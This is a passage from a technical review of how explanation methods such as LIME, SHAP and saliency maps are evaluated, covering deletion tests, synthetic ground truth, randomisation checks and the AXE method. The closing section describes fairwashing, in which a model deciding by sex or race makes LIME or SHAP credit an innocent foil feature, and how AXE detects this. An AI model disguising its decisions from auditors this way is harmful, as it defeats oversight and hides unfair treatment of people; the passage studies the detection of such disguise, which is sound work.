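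*DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, compared how different faithfulness measures ranked explanation methods. Five measures, including sufficiency and a score based on the deletion curve, agreed strongly. Infidelity and a measure of monotonicity agreed with none of the others and did not reliably separate the explanation methods. If the five measures that agreed remove features in similar ways, they could share the same errors, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence that their rankings are right.

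*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found moderate agreement between its new measure and two older ones. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the average rank correlation was 0.433 with infidelity and 0.452 with faithfulness correlation, which relates the scores of random groups of features to the effect of removing them. Each correlation compares only four explanation methods. The study used small random changes for infidelity and replaced 30% of the features with their averages for faithfulness correlation. In *DocXEval*, infidelity did not agree with the other measures, but that study may have used different settings.

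Deletion and insertion tests disagree most sharply on images. In Zhang and McMillan's tests of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of eleven existing methods, 0.065, and the worst insertion score, 0.154. Grad-CAM scored 0.139 on deletion and 0.563 on insertion. This may be because integrated gradients marks scattered pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, which would make the predicted probability fall quickly regardless of what the pixels show.

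*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion. It favors deletion because its altered images start close to the real one, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. The argument is reasonable, but the paper's own method also does best on deletion. The fill value is another source of disagreement, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of methods on both curves is highly sensitive to it.

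*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes choosing between measures by their "diagnosticity", the probability that a measure scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Calculating this requires pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known. Shanklin and colleagues describe the comparison as between faithful explanations and random ones. This is an easy test, and a measure could pass it but still misrank two serious candidates.

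### A high score by a different route

Even if an altered image restores the original output, the model may have reached that output in a different way. Zhang and McMillan demonstrate this by searching directly for the pixel ranking with the highest insertion score. On ResNet-50, their search scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, and the resulting maps were fragmented patches. When they applied the same kind of search to completely black images, the network output the requested class for 97% of the targets, although a black image contains no evidence for any class.

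They then looked inside the network, at channels, which are groups of units that each respond to one kind of pattern:

1. Run the original image and switch off channels in a late layer one by one, each time choosing the channel whose loss lowers the predicted class's probability most.
2. Stop once the probability has fallen below half its original value.
3. Repeat the insertion test with those channels still off, and divide the new score by the old one.

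A low ratio means the insertion score depended on the channels behind the original prediction. On ResNet-50, the ratio was between 0.38 and 0.46 for the existing methods in the main comparison, but 0.82 for the direct search. Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged, so the difference comes from which channels are off. The direct search had mostly found pixels that trigger the right answer through other channels.

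The direct search had the worst deletion score in the comparison, 0.207, which was some warning. Zhang and McMillan also repaired the search by blocking steps that would push the network's internal activity further from its values on the original image. With this change, the insertion score fell to 0.590, still above every existing method's, and the ratio fell to 0.42. The black-image search succeeded for only 0.1% of targets.

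These results count most against methods that optimise the test score, such as the search over masking orders in Madsen and colleagues' experiments. The older methods showed no comparable rerouting on ResNet-50. The ratio has no natural threshold, because every altered image changes the network's internal activity somewhat. On a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels, the direct search scored 0.453, slightly below two established methods. The channel test also needs access to the network's inner layers, so someone who can only query the model cannot run it.

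## Comparing explanations with known importance scores

Changing an input and watching the output checks an explanation indirectly. A tester who knows the correct importance scores can compare them directly with the explanation's scores. Nobody knows the correct scores for a real black-box model, so researchers create cases where the scores are known. Some generate data from a rule they choose, and others explain a model that is simple enough to read.

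### Data with a planted rule

Since fidelity does not show whether a surrogate has the right reasons, Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, built generators that supply the reasons along with the decisions. The one for tables of numbers, Seneca-RC, works as follows:

1. Make up a formula from the features, possibly including sines and cosines, and use it to sort points into two classes.
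2. For the instance being explained, find the nearest point on the boundary between the classes.
3. Calculate the formula's derivative there, which is how fast its value changes with each feature. These are the true scores.

Suppose the formula is x₀² − x₁ and the boundary is where it equals zero. The derivative is (2x₀, −1). An instance whose nearest boundary point is (0, 0) gets true scores of (0, −1), and one whose nearest boundary point is (2, 4) gets (4, −1). The same formula can therefore give different instances different scores, as a test of local explanations requires.

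Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, summarises Guidotti's findings. Rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the true rule as the number of features grew. Methods that give importance scores overlooked some relevant features and gave others the wrong weight.

Known importance scores can change with the set of instances being explained. The software library teex includes a version of Seneca-RC, which teex's *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations* demonstrates on an instance with four features. The library rescales each feature's scores to run from −1 to 1 across all the instances the user explains together. The example's true scores are therefore (1, 1, 0.19, −0.30) in a set of 100 instances, (1, 1, 1, −1) in a set of ten, and (1, 1, 1, 1) on its own, even though the formula and the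 instance stay the same. Because the library rescales each feature separately, the scores also cannot be used to tell which of two features matters more.

Something similar may have happened in one of Rahnama's examples, which uses the formula 2x₀ − x₁. Its derivative is (2, −1), but Rahnama reports that Seneca-RC gave every instance true importance scores of (1, −1), which treat the two features as equally important.

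### When the model has not learned the rule

Rahnama's main objection to synthetic data is that an explanation should describe the model, and a model trained on the data may not have learned the rule that produced them. If the model relies on something else, an accurate explanation will score poorly, which is the blame problem again.

Some planted rules also come with importance scores that don't reflect differences between rows. In the Orange Skin dataset, which Chen, Song and colleagues used in 2018, each row has ten features, and the label depends on the sum of the squares of the first four. The known scores give those four features the same importance in every row. But if a row's first feature is 3 and the next three are close to 0, the first feature accounts for nearly all of the sum.

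OpenXAI, a benchmark that Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released in 2022, tries to provide known importance scores for local explanations by generating separate clusters of points and choosing at random which features matter in each. Rahnama trained a neural network on such data and plotted its decisions. For one cluster, OpenXAI's answer key gave no importance to the feature on the horizontal axis, even though the nearest part of the network's decision boundary separated the classes along that feature. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) explain in *XAI-Units* that this can happen because the proof behind the answer key assumes the most accurate possible model, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

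*AGOP-IxG*, the 2026 benchmark for tabular data, deals with part of the problem by scoring explanations only where the trained model predicts the right class. That leaves about 921 of 1,000 test rows on its linear dataset and about 840 on the one with interactions between features. This filter can't remove rows where the model predicts the right class from the wrong features.

But this objection does not apply to Guidotti's original procedure. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that the procedure explains synthetic classifiers that follow the planted rule, not models trained on data from the rule. The rule therefore cannot be lost in training. According to the teex documentation, Guidotti designed the method to generate transparent classifiers, and it was only later used to generate data.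 Rahnama's logistic regression, trained on Seneca-RC's output, is an example of that later use.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that classifiers built without training can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs. A method that uses a network's internal activity or gradients cannot be tested on a classifier that is not a network.

### Weights and contributions

A tester can also train an ordinary model that people can read. The known importance scores then come from the model itself, so it doesn't matter whether the model learned the rule behind the data.

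Take a logistic regression with two features,

log-odds = 2x₀ − x₁

and two instances, (3, 1) and (0.1, 4). The log-odds are 5 for the first and −3.8 for the second, which correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 2.2%.

OpenXAI also has a test of this kind, which uses the weights as the true scores, here (2, −1) for both instances. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, found this in OpenXAI's code because the OpenXAI paper doesn't mention it directly. They object that a single set of scores shared by every instance is a global explanation, and that evaluating local explanations against it can lead to wrong conclusions.

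Rahnama and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by the feature's value. These contributions are (6, −1) for the first instance and (0.2, −4) for the second. In the second instance, x₁ has a much larger contribution in absolute size than x₀, although x₀ has the larger weight. The contributions add up to the log-odds and differ between instances, so Rahnama and colleagues regard them as a local standard. The same idea works for Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that fits a separate bell curve to each feature in each class. A feature's contribution is then the logarithm of how many times more likely its value is in one class than in the other.

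The criticism of the weights is a little unfair, because a local explanation can be the same everywhere if the model behaves the same way everywhere. Raising x₀ by 1 increases the log-odds by 2 for both instances, and someone who wants to know what a change would do needs that number. But the weights are the wrong standard for someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed to the score they already have.

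The choice of standard also favours some methods over others. Agarwal and colleagues found that gradient methods such as SmoothGrad matched OpenXAI's standard better than LIME and SHAP did. But the gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so a method that reports gradients, unlike one that reports contributions, will match this standard almost by definition.

### Zero or the average

SHAP does not measure from zero. It measures from the model's average output, so for a weighted sum like this one each feature's score is

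weight × (value − average value)

Suppose the averages of the two features are (3, 0). In the first instance, x₀ equals its average, so x₀ gets a score of 0 and x₁ gets −1. These scores and the average log-odds of 6 add up to the correct total of 5.

| Standard | Instance (3, 1) | Instance (0.1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Contributions, measured from zero | 6, −1 | 0.2, −4 |
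| SHAP, measured from the average | 0, −1 | −5.8, −4 |

In both instances, SHAP and the contributions disagree about which feature comes first. Even if SHAP is calculated perfectly, the rank correlation between them is −1, the worst possible score, whichever one is used as the standard. Neither is simply wrong, because the contributions describe how the log-odds add up from zero, while SHAP describes how an instance differs from an average one.

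In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, an earlier version of the work, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) anticipate the objection that infinitely many lists of numbers add up to the same output. They reply that theirs is the "only" decomposition that the model uses. But the model can also be written using z = x₀ − 3, so that log-odds = 6 + 2z − x₁. The output stays the same for every instance, yet the contributions at (3, 1) become (0, −1), the same as SHAP's. Recording temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius is this kind of change, because the two scales put zero in different places.

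Measuring from zero makes sense if zero means that something is absent, as in a count of missed payments, but it works badly if zero carries information. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 0, which ought to matter a great deal to a model of heart disease but scores 0 because any weight multiplied by 0 is 0. A worked example by Rahnama and colleagues has the same problem. They train a logistic regression on the logical AND of two inputs, which is true only if both are 1. For the input (1, 0), their standard assigns 0.422 to the first feature and 0 to the second. They conclude that only the first contributes, even though the AND is false because the second input is 0.

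Even when we use the average, the scores of correlated features can depend on how features are removed. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) lists three common ways to remove a feature when calculating Shapley scores: replace it with a fixed value, average over all its values in the data, or average only over values that are plausible given the remaining features. Suppose the data also contain x₂, an exact copy of x₀ that the model ignores. The first two options give x₂ a score of 0. The third splits x₀'s credit equally between the copies, because the value of either one determines the other's. In the second instance, each copy therefore gets −2.9, and x₁, at −4, now ranks first.

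Enouen and Liu prefer the third option because they think the other two put too much weight on the model's formula and too little on the relationships in the data. Crediting a column the model doesn't use looks like a mistake if the aim is faithfulness, but it may still be useful to someone using the data to learn about the outcome.

*Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) points out that a model with correlated components has no unique additive explanation, even if the model itself is additive. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) also start from the fact that one prediction can have contradictory explanations, and propose a test that doesn't require an ideal explanation for comparison.

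Benchmarks use different reference points for known importance scores, and *AGOP-IxG* uses two. On its linear dataset, it multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average. On its other datasets, it multiplies the slope by the feature's value, so the reference point is zero. The two reference points are the same if the features average zero, but a benchmark that used both formulas on other data could end up with two incompatible sets of scores.

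### How LIME and SHAP scored

Rahnama and colleagues ran their test on 40 tabular datasets. They trained linear regressions on the 20 for predicting a number, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes models on the 20 for predicting a class. They compared the contributions with explanations from LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. Their main measure was the rank correlation, and they expected a good method to average above 0.7.

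| Method | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.885 | 0.258 | 0.137 |
| SHAP | 0.920 | 0.212 | 0.228 |
| LPI | 0.677 | 0.237 | 0.115 |

They conclude that LIME and SHAP pass the test for linear regression but cannot be trusted in high-stakes classification. They suggest this may be because the classifiers have more complex decision boundaries and because LIME and SHAP fit linear surrogates to probabilities.

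Neither reason applies to the logistic regressions. Their boundaries are the simplest kind, a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Rahnama and colleagues also had every method explain the log-odds instead of the probability, and the log-odds are a weighted sum, like the output of a linear regression. A method that does well on linear regression should therefore do well on logistic regression too.

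The difference seems to come from the data. Six of the classification datasets contain only numeric features, and the other fourteen have at least two categorical features, such as occupation. Averaging the published scores separately for each group gives very different results.

| Method | Logistic, 6 numeric datasets | Logistic, 14 with categories | Naive Bayes, 6 numeric datasets | Naive Bayes, 14 with categories |
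|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| LPI | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.68 | −0.13 |

Rahnama and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the number of categorical features rises, but it falls almost to zero even on datasets with only a few. On the Audit data, which have 23 numeric features and three categorical ones, no method scored above 0.08 for logistic regression.

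One likely cause is that SHAP measures each feature from its average, while the contributions in the key are measured from zero. Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numeric features, which sets their averages to zero and removes the difference. But they turned each categorical feature into a set of columns, one per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for the rest, and these columns do not average zero. If the column "rents their home" has a weight of 2 and 60% of people rent, a homeowner, who has a 0 in that column, gets a contribution of 0 but a SHAP score of 2 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.2. With many such columns, even an exact SHAP explanation will disagree with the key.

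The earlier paper supports the same conclusion. It used the same 20 classification datasets and reported much higher averages, with LPI in first place at 0.55 for logistic regression. LPI's scores on the six numeric datasets are identical in both papers, but its scores on all fourteen datasets with categorical features differ. On the Titanic passenger data, the score went from 0.74 to −0.04. The treatment of categorical columns evidently changed between the two versions, and the conclusions about the methods changed too.

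There is a further oddity in the comparison between SHAP and LPI. Rahnama and colleagues present it as a contest between explanations that add up to the output and explanations that do not, and they conclude that adding up is an advantage for linear regression. For a weighted sum, though, replacing a feature's value with values from other rows changes the output on average by

weight × (average value − value)

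This is SHAP's score with the opposite sign. The same holds for naive Bayes, because its log-odds are also a sum of separate terms. The test uses only the size of each explanation's scores, so with the same reference data the two methods should get the same marks. On the Quakes data, they got 0.845 and −0.105. The difference must come from the reference data, the sampling or the code, since the formulas differ only in sign.

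A result on the Haberman data looks suspicious for the same reason. The reported correlation between SHAP's scores for the logistic regression and the contributions is 0.46. If the reference data were the training rows, the two should match almost exactly, because the dataset has only three numeric features and SHAP's software can try every subset of them.

Rahnama exempts this kind of test from the blame problem, and reading the true scores from the model does rule out the model as the cause of a poor result. But the cause could still be the scores used as ground truth or the tester's set-up, and here these seem to explain more of the poor results than the explanation methods do.

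### Which explanation is closer?

Even when the true importance scores are agreed, the tester has to decide what counts as close to them. Suppose the true scores are (3, 2, 1), explanation A gives (9, 6, 3), and explanation B gives (2.4, 2.5, 1).

| Measure | A: (9, 6, 3) | B: (2.4, 2.5, 1) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (higher is better) | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 1 | 0.98 | A |
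| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 7.5 | 0.8 | B |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. A's scores are all three times too large, but their order and proportions are right. B's scores are all nearly right, but the wrong feature comes first. A lender who must state the principal reasons for a refusal would do better with A, while an applicant who wants to know how much each problem added to their score would do better with B.

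Rahnama makes the same point with an example from the paper with Bütepage and colleagues, but the example doesn't support it. The true scores are (0.32, 0.2, 0.42), and the two explanations are (0.21, 0.1, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.3, 0.12). All three measures favour the first explanation, although according to the text only rank correlation does, while cosine and Euclidean similarity favour the second. The printed cosine similarity is 0.99 for the first, against 0.81 for the second. The "Euclidean similarity" of 0.179 printed for the first is its distance from the true scores, so lower is better. The second explanation's distance is 0.335, not the printed 0.28.

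The experiments of Rahnama and colleagues support the point much better. For logistic regression, LIME had the best average by rank correlation (0.258), LPI by cosine similarity (0.253) and SHAP by Euclidean similarity (0.503). However, they found no significant difference between the methods' scores across datasets for either of the two classifiers, so chance may partly explain which method came first on each measure.

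Rescaling the data also changed whether LIME or SHAP scored higher. With standardised features, LIME led SHAP for logistic regression by 0.258 to 0.212 on rank correlation. With min-max scaling, SHAP led by 0.239 to 0.165, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. Min-max scaling usually puts zero at a feature's lowest value instead of its average, which changes the contributions used as the truth. This change probably accounts for part of the apparent effect on the explanations.

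Rahnama and colleagues recommend rank correlation for tabular data, because users usually see features in order of importance. They acknowledge that it works poorly when many features don't matter. Suppose five features out of 20 have distinct true scores and the other 15 have true scores of zero. An explanation that ranks the five perfectly but gives the others slightly different tiny scores gets a rank correlation of only 0.76. With 100 irrelevant features instead of 15, the figure drops to 0.37. The measure penalises the explanation for ranking irrelevant features whose true scores are tied. Categorical data produce many such ties, since every category that doesn't apply contributes zero. Comparing only the first few features would avoid most of this penalty.

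### From simple models to complex ones

People use LIME and SHAP on models they cannot interpret, so testing these methods on interpretable models is useful only if the results carry over. Rahnama warns that a method that explains an interpretable model accurately may still fail on a black box. Rahnama and colleagues therefore treat their test as a sanity check, which can rule out a method but cannot show that it works on black boxes. They argue that a method that is inaccurate on simple models is "very unlikely" to be accurate on complex ones.

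That rule of thumb is sensible but has exceptions. LIME's default bins for tabular data suit a linear model poorly, but they would perfectly suit a model that outputs 1 for values inside the instance's bin and 0 for all others, as a decision tree might. A test on linear models would therefore underrate LIME for some tree-based models.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, especially for SHAP. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP scores are enough to answer questions about a set of possible models only if those models have no interactions between features. Their definition of interactions includes correlated features that duplicate one another's information. A weighted sum of independent features has no interactions, so it tests SHAP where SHAP is most reliable. In the loan example, the joint effect of a short history and high utilisation made the Shapley scores hard to interpret,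 and no linear regression contains such an effect.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, went beyond linear models by deriving true scores from the structure of formulas, neural networks and generalised additive models. They tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones. Every method eventually failed to credit the right features, especially when the model's decisions involved interactions between features.

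Before using SHAP on a real model, Enouen and Liu suggest training a generalised additive model on the same data. If it predicts as well as the black box, interactions between features probably matter little and SHAP's scores can generally be trusted. If it does much worse, as in their experiments on classifying photographs of birds, users should be wary of the scores. Users can therefore check whether a result on simple models is relevant to their own. But if the additive model predicts as well as the black box, a lender might reasonably use it instead and read the reasons for a decision from its curve for each feature.

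### Benchmarks with built-in answers

*XAI-Units* comes closest to testing complex behaviour while the correct importance scores are still known. Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network does one specific thing, and pair each with a matching dataset. They compare this to unit testing in software, where programmers check one function at a time. In one network, a categorical feature cancels the effect of a numeric one, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring when a patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. In another, the weight of a numeric feature depends on a category, as the importance of salary in a credit score might depend on age.

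Nobody trains these networks, so there is no doubt about whether they learned the rule. Unlike Guidotti's rule-based classifiers, they can also be used to test gradient methods. The tests exposed a discrepancy in how a widely used software library implements one of the methods. Researchers using a benchmark that compared only finished rankings might have mistaken this for a weakness of the method.

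Lee and colleagues say that their design avoids the blame problem. Their handcrafted networks do remove the doubt about the model, but as the loan model showed, knowing a model's mechanism does not always determine the true importance scores. They list no true scores for two of their tabular tests, including the one for arbitrary logical formulas, and use sensitivity or infidelity instead. For images, they expect a good method to highlight the object in the foreground if the model is well trained, but this again leaves open what the model has learned.

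The older kind of benchmark is still in use. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) presents networks that supply their own importance scores and tests them on XAI-Bench, which draws features from a bell-shaped distribution and calculates the outcome with a linear, curved or stepped formula. For comparison, it applies LIME, SHAP and a random guesser, which provides a useful minimum, to a different network that is not interpretable. Because the methods explain different models, the new networks could score higher by learning the formula better, even if LIME and SHAP described the other network accurately.

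Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this by taking the true scores from the trained model after all. They distinguish the features responsible for the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction, and they want explanations to identify the latter, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Their framework extends FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures by Hesse and colleagues in which the tester can remove a beak or a wing. The true score of a part is

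model's output on the whole input − model's output without that part

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply this to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and they report significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods.

This is a deletion test in which the tester controls how the data are made. The altered input need not contain artefacts, because a generator can draw a bird without wings, whereas someone editing a photograph has to fill the hole where the wings were. But the formula still removes one part at a time. If either of two parts is enough on its own to produce the model's output, removing just one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a "true" score of 0 and any explanation that names them loses marks.

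## Testing by randomising the model, predicting its outputs and auditing

If an explanation describes a model, randomising the model should change the explanation. This test needs no known importance scores and removes no features. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied it to saliency maps, which show the importance score of every pixel in an image. They were worried because an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any model, produces images that look very similar to saliency maps. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake the outline of a bird for the reason a network recognised the bird.

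### Scrambling the weights

The main version of the test works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map of an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and so on, until no trained weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled single layers while leaving the others unchanged. In a separate test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images, so their explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

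Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. They concluded that these two methods cannot help debug a model.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the tester kept the signs of the scores. A simpler method, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, behaves similarly. Suppose three pixels have values of 5, 0 and 3, and a linear model gives them weights of 1, 2 and −1. The scores are 5, 0 and −3. If scrambling changes the weights to −2, 1 and 1, the scores become −10, 0 and 3. The rank correlation between the two explanations is −1 with the signs, but 1 without them, because both then rank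 the pixels in the same order. The black pixel has a value of 0, so it scores 0 whatever the weights are, and the object's shape stays visible in the map. On Inception v3, the signed correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the map still looked like the bird.

This study tested only methods that use the network's gradients, so it provides no evidence about LIME or SHAP. Several of the methods passed. Rahnama incorrectly reports that most failed, including model-agnostic ones, which need only a model's inputs and outputs.

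### Why a good explanation can fail

Rahnama finds the blame problem here too, because a model may still make meaningful predictions after randomisation. As evidence, Rahnama notes that networks can memorise random labels, but that concerns training on such labels, not randomising a trained network's weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence.

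A partly randomised network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the randomised upper layers. If the output of φ does not depend on the surface of a lake in a photograph, neither does the output of g. A correct explanation must therefore give the lake a score of zero both before and after the randomisation.

Parts of the image that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues prove that if two groups of units of the same size feed into a unit with randomised weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When they scrambled single layers in one such network, ResNet-34, its outputs remained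 clearly correlated with the original ones. If scrambling a layer does not change the model much, an accurate explanation should not change much either.

The test also has the opposite flaw, since random noise passes it easily. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM, a common measure of image similarity that depends on how two maps vary together. Two unrelated maps of random dots have almost no similarity, so a method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising a network may also make its gradients noisier.

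Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one that blurs an image's 30 highest-scoring patches. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on the blurring test, although it does worse than both under randomisation. The two tests therefore can't both be good at ranking methods by faithfulness. Guided backpropagation may still be unfaithful, because a map of outlines could do well on the blurring test simply by finding the object. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether an explanation responds to the model at all, and not to compare methods that pass.

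### One object in the picture

The choice of images can also make an explanation method fail the test. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps even if the method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ.

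In one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, and both were right 99% of the time. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, as plain gradients did, because it highlighted the relevant object in both tasks and its maps for the trained networks looked different from those for random ones.

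The results are mostly example pictures, and Adebayo and colleagues warned against judging pictures by eye. Here, though, the tasks determine which object a successful network has to use, so readers can check whether the pictures highlight that object. The experiments are small, but they show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Its failure on ordinary images therefore does not prove that it ignores the model.

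### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages the explanations of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and scrambles the network from the bottom up. Averaging made gradient methods look worse, as expected if noise had been helping them. But the largest gap in similarity between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging also means that the tester judges a smoothed map, even when users receive the plain gradient map.

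Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It compares their complexity before and after the whole network is random:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

The tester measures complexity by sorting a map's scores into bins and calculating the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly. If 90% of the scores are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomisation spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the explanation's test score is about 3.3. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful explanation to have a test score above zero, because a random network should have less to explain.

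This fix creates another problem, because moving every score to a different pixel leaves the bins unchanged. An explanation that had changed completely could therefore still get a result of 0. A low result may mean that the method does not depend on the model, or only that its maps for the trained and random networks are equally complicated.

The original test is still in use. Dembinsky and colleagues include it in their 2025 catalogue as a test of whether explanations reflect the model's reasoning. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after top-down scrambling to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Random noise would also produce low similarity, so the result supports only the weaker conclusion that the image alone does not determine the maps.

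### Asking people to predict the output

Another approach is to give people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output, which Rahnama calls model replay. If they succeed, the explanation has presumably taught them something about the model. Rawal and colleagues cite several user studies to support the view that an explanation's main purpose is to help people predict what a model will do. But they also cite a survey of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods, of which only one in seven included a user study and one in three relied entirely on anecdotes.

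Rahnama mainly objects that people may predict the model's output from what they already know. Suppose a model that chooses between two labels is right on 90 of 100 cases. Someone who knows all the right answers can ignore the explanation and still match the model 90 times. If the tester chooses 50 cases that the model gets right and 50 that it gets wrong, the same person matches it only 50 times, no better than guessing. A control group that sees the cases without explanations would show how much of any remaining success comes from prior knowledge.

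The explanation can also reveal the output. SHAP's contributions and base value add up to the model's output, so a participant who sees them can add them to get the answer, even if the contributions are attached to the wrong features. The tester should therefore show explanations for some cases and ask for predictions on others, or ask what would happen if one feature changed.

Participants can get the second question wrong even when the explanation is correct. Someone who sees applicant A's Shapley score of 2 for utilisation might expect the output to fall by 2 if that problem went away, when it would actually fall by 4. People can also fail because they don't understand the features or because the explanation is badly presented. A bad result may therefore be due to the explanation, the participants or the question.

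Some researchers instead measure how closely an explanation matches the reasons people would give. This tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Rahnama points out that models and people can solve the same task in different ways, and the more the model's reasoning differs from people's, the worse a faithful explanation will score on this test.

### AXE

Rawal and colleagues replace the human participant with an algorithm. Their method, AXE, counts an explanation as good if the features it ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. They base it on three principles:

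- **Local contextualisation:** the test should not favour the same explanation for every instance.
- **Model relativism:** it should not favour the same explanation for every model.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** its result should not depend on how the model treats artificial inputs unlike the data.

To score an explanation, AXE takes these steps:

1. Select the n features with the largest importance scores, ignoring their signs.
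2. Hide the other columns of the dataset.
3. Find the k rows most similar to the instance on the selected features.
4. Predict the model's output for the instance from its outputs for those k rows.
5. Compare the prediction with the model's actual output.

Each explanation can select different columns, but nobody retrains or alters the black-box model. The test also uses the model's outputs instead of the true labels, so an explanation of a wrong prediction can still score well.

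In one of Rawal and colleagues' examples, the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive. For the instance (2, 2), rows with a similar x₁ nearly all have an output of 1, so an explanation that selects x₁ scores about 1. Rows with a similar x₂ include both positive and negative values of x₁, so their outputs are mixed, and an explanation that selects x₂ scores about 0.5. A test that adds small amounts of noise to one feature could not distinguish these explanations, because small changes to x₁ leave it positive and the model ignores x₂, so the output stays at 1 whichever feature is changed.

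AXE can also handle the switch problem, in which s determines whether x₁ or x₂ sets the outcome. An explanation that always selects the right x scores 100% if the data contain enough rows. One that always selects the wrong x scores 50%, because x₁ and x₂ agree in half of the rows. AXE therefore separates the methods on average without retraining the model, but in any single row where x₁ and x₂ agree, it scores the wrong explanation as correct.

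### Catching a disguised model

The main experiment concerns fairwashing, the hiding of a model's unfair behaviour behind innocent-looking explanations. Rawal and colleagues recreated an attack in which a model decides by sex or race alone but causes LIME or SHAP to attribute its decisions to an irrelevant feature, called a foil. They used data on German credit applicants, defendants scored by COMPAS, and crime in American communities. The table gives the average AXE scores of single-feature explanations for the models built to fool LIME with one foil.

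| Dataset | Sex or race (correct) | Foil | Another feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.617 |
| COMPAS | 0.992 | 0.739 | 0.534 |
| Communities and crime | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.793 |

AXE scored the correct explanations above the foils for all ten models in the experiment. A test that adds noise to the feature named as most important failed for three of them, and one that adds noise to unimportant features failed for seven. Rawal and colleagues also used four datasets to compare seven explanation methods, one of which produced random scores. Both noise-based tests ranked the random method surprisingly high.

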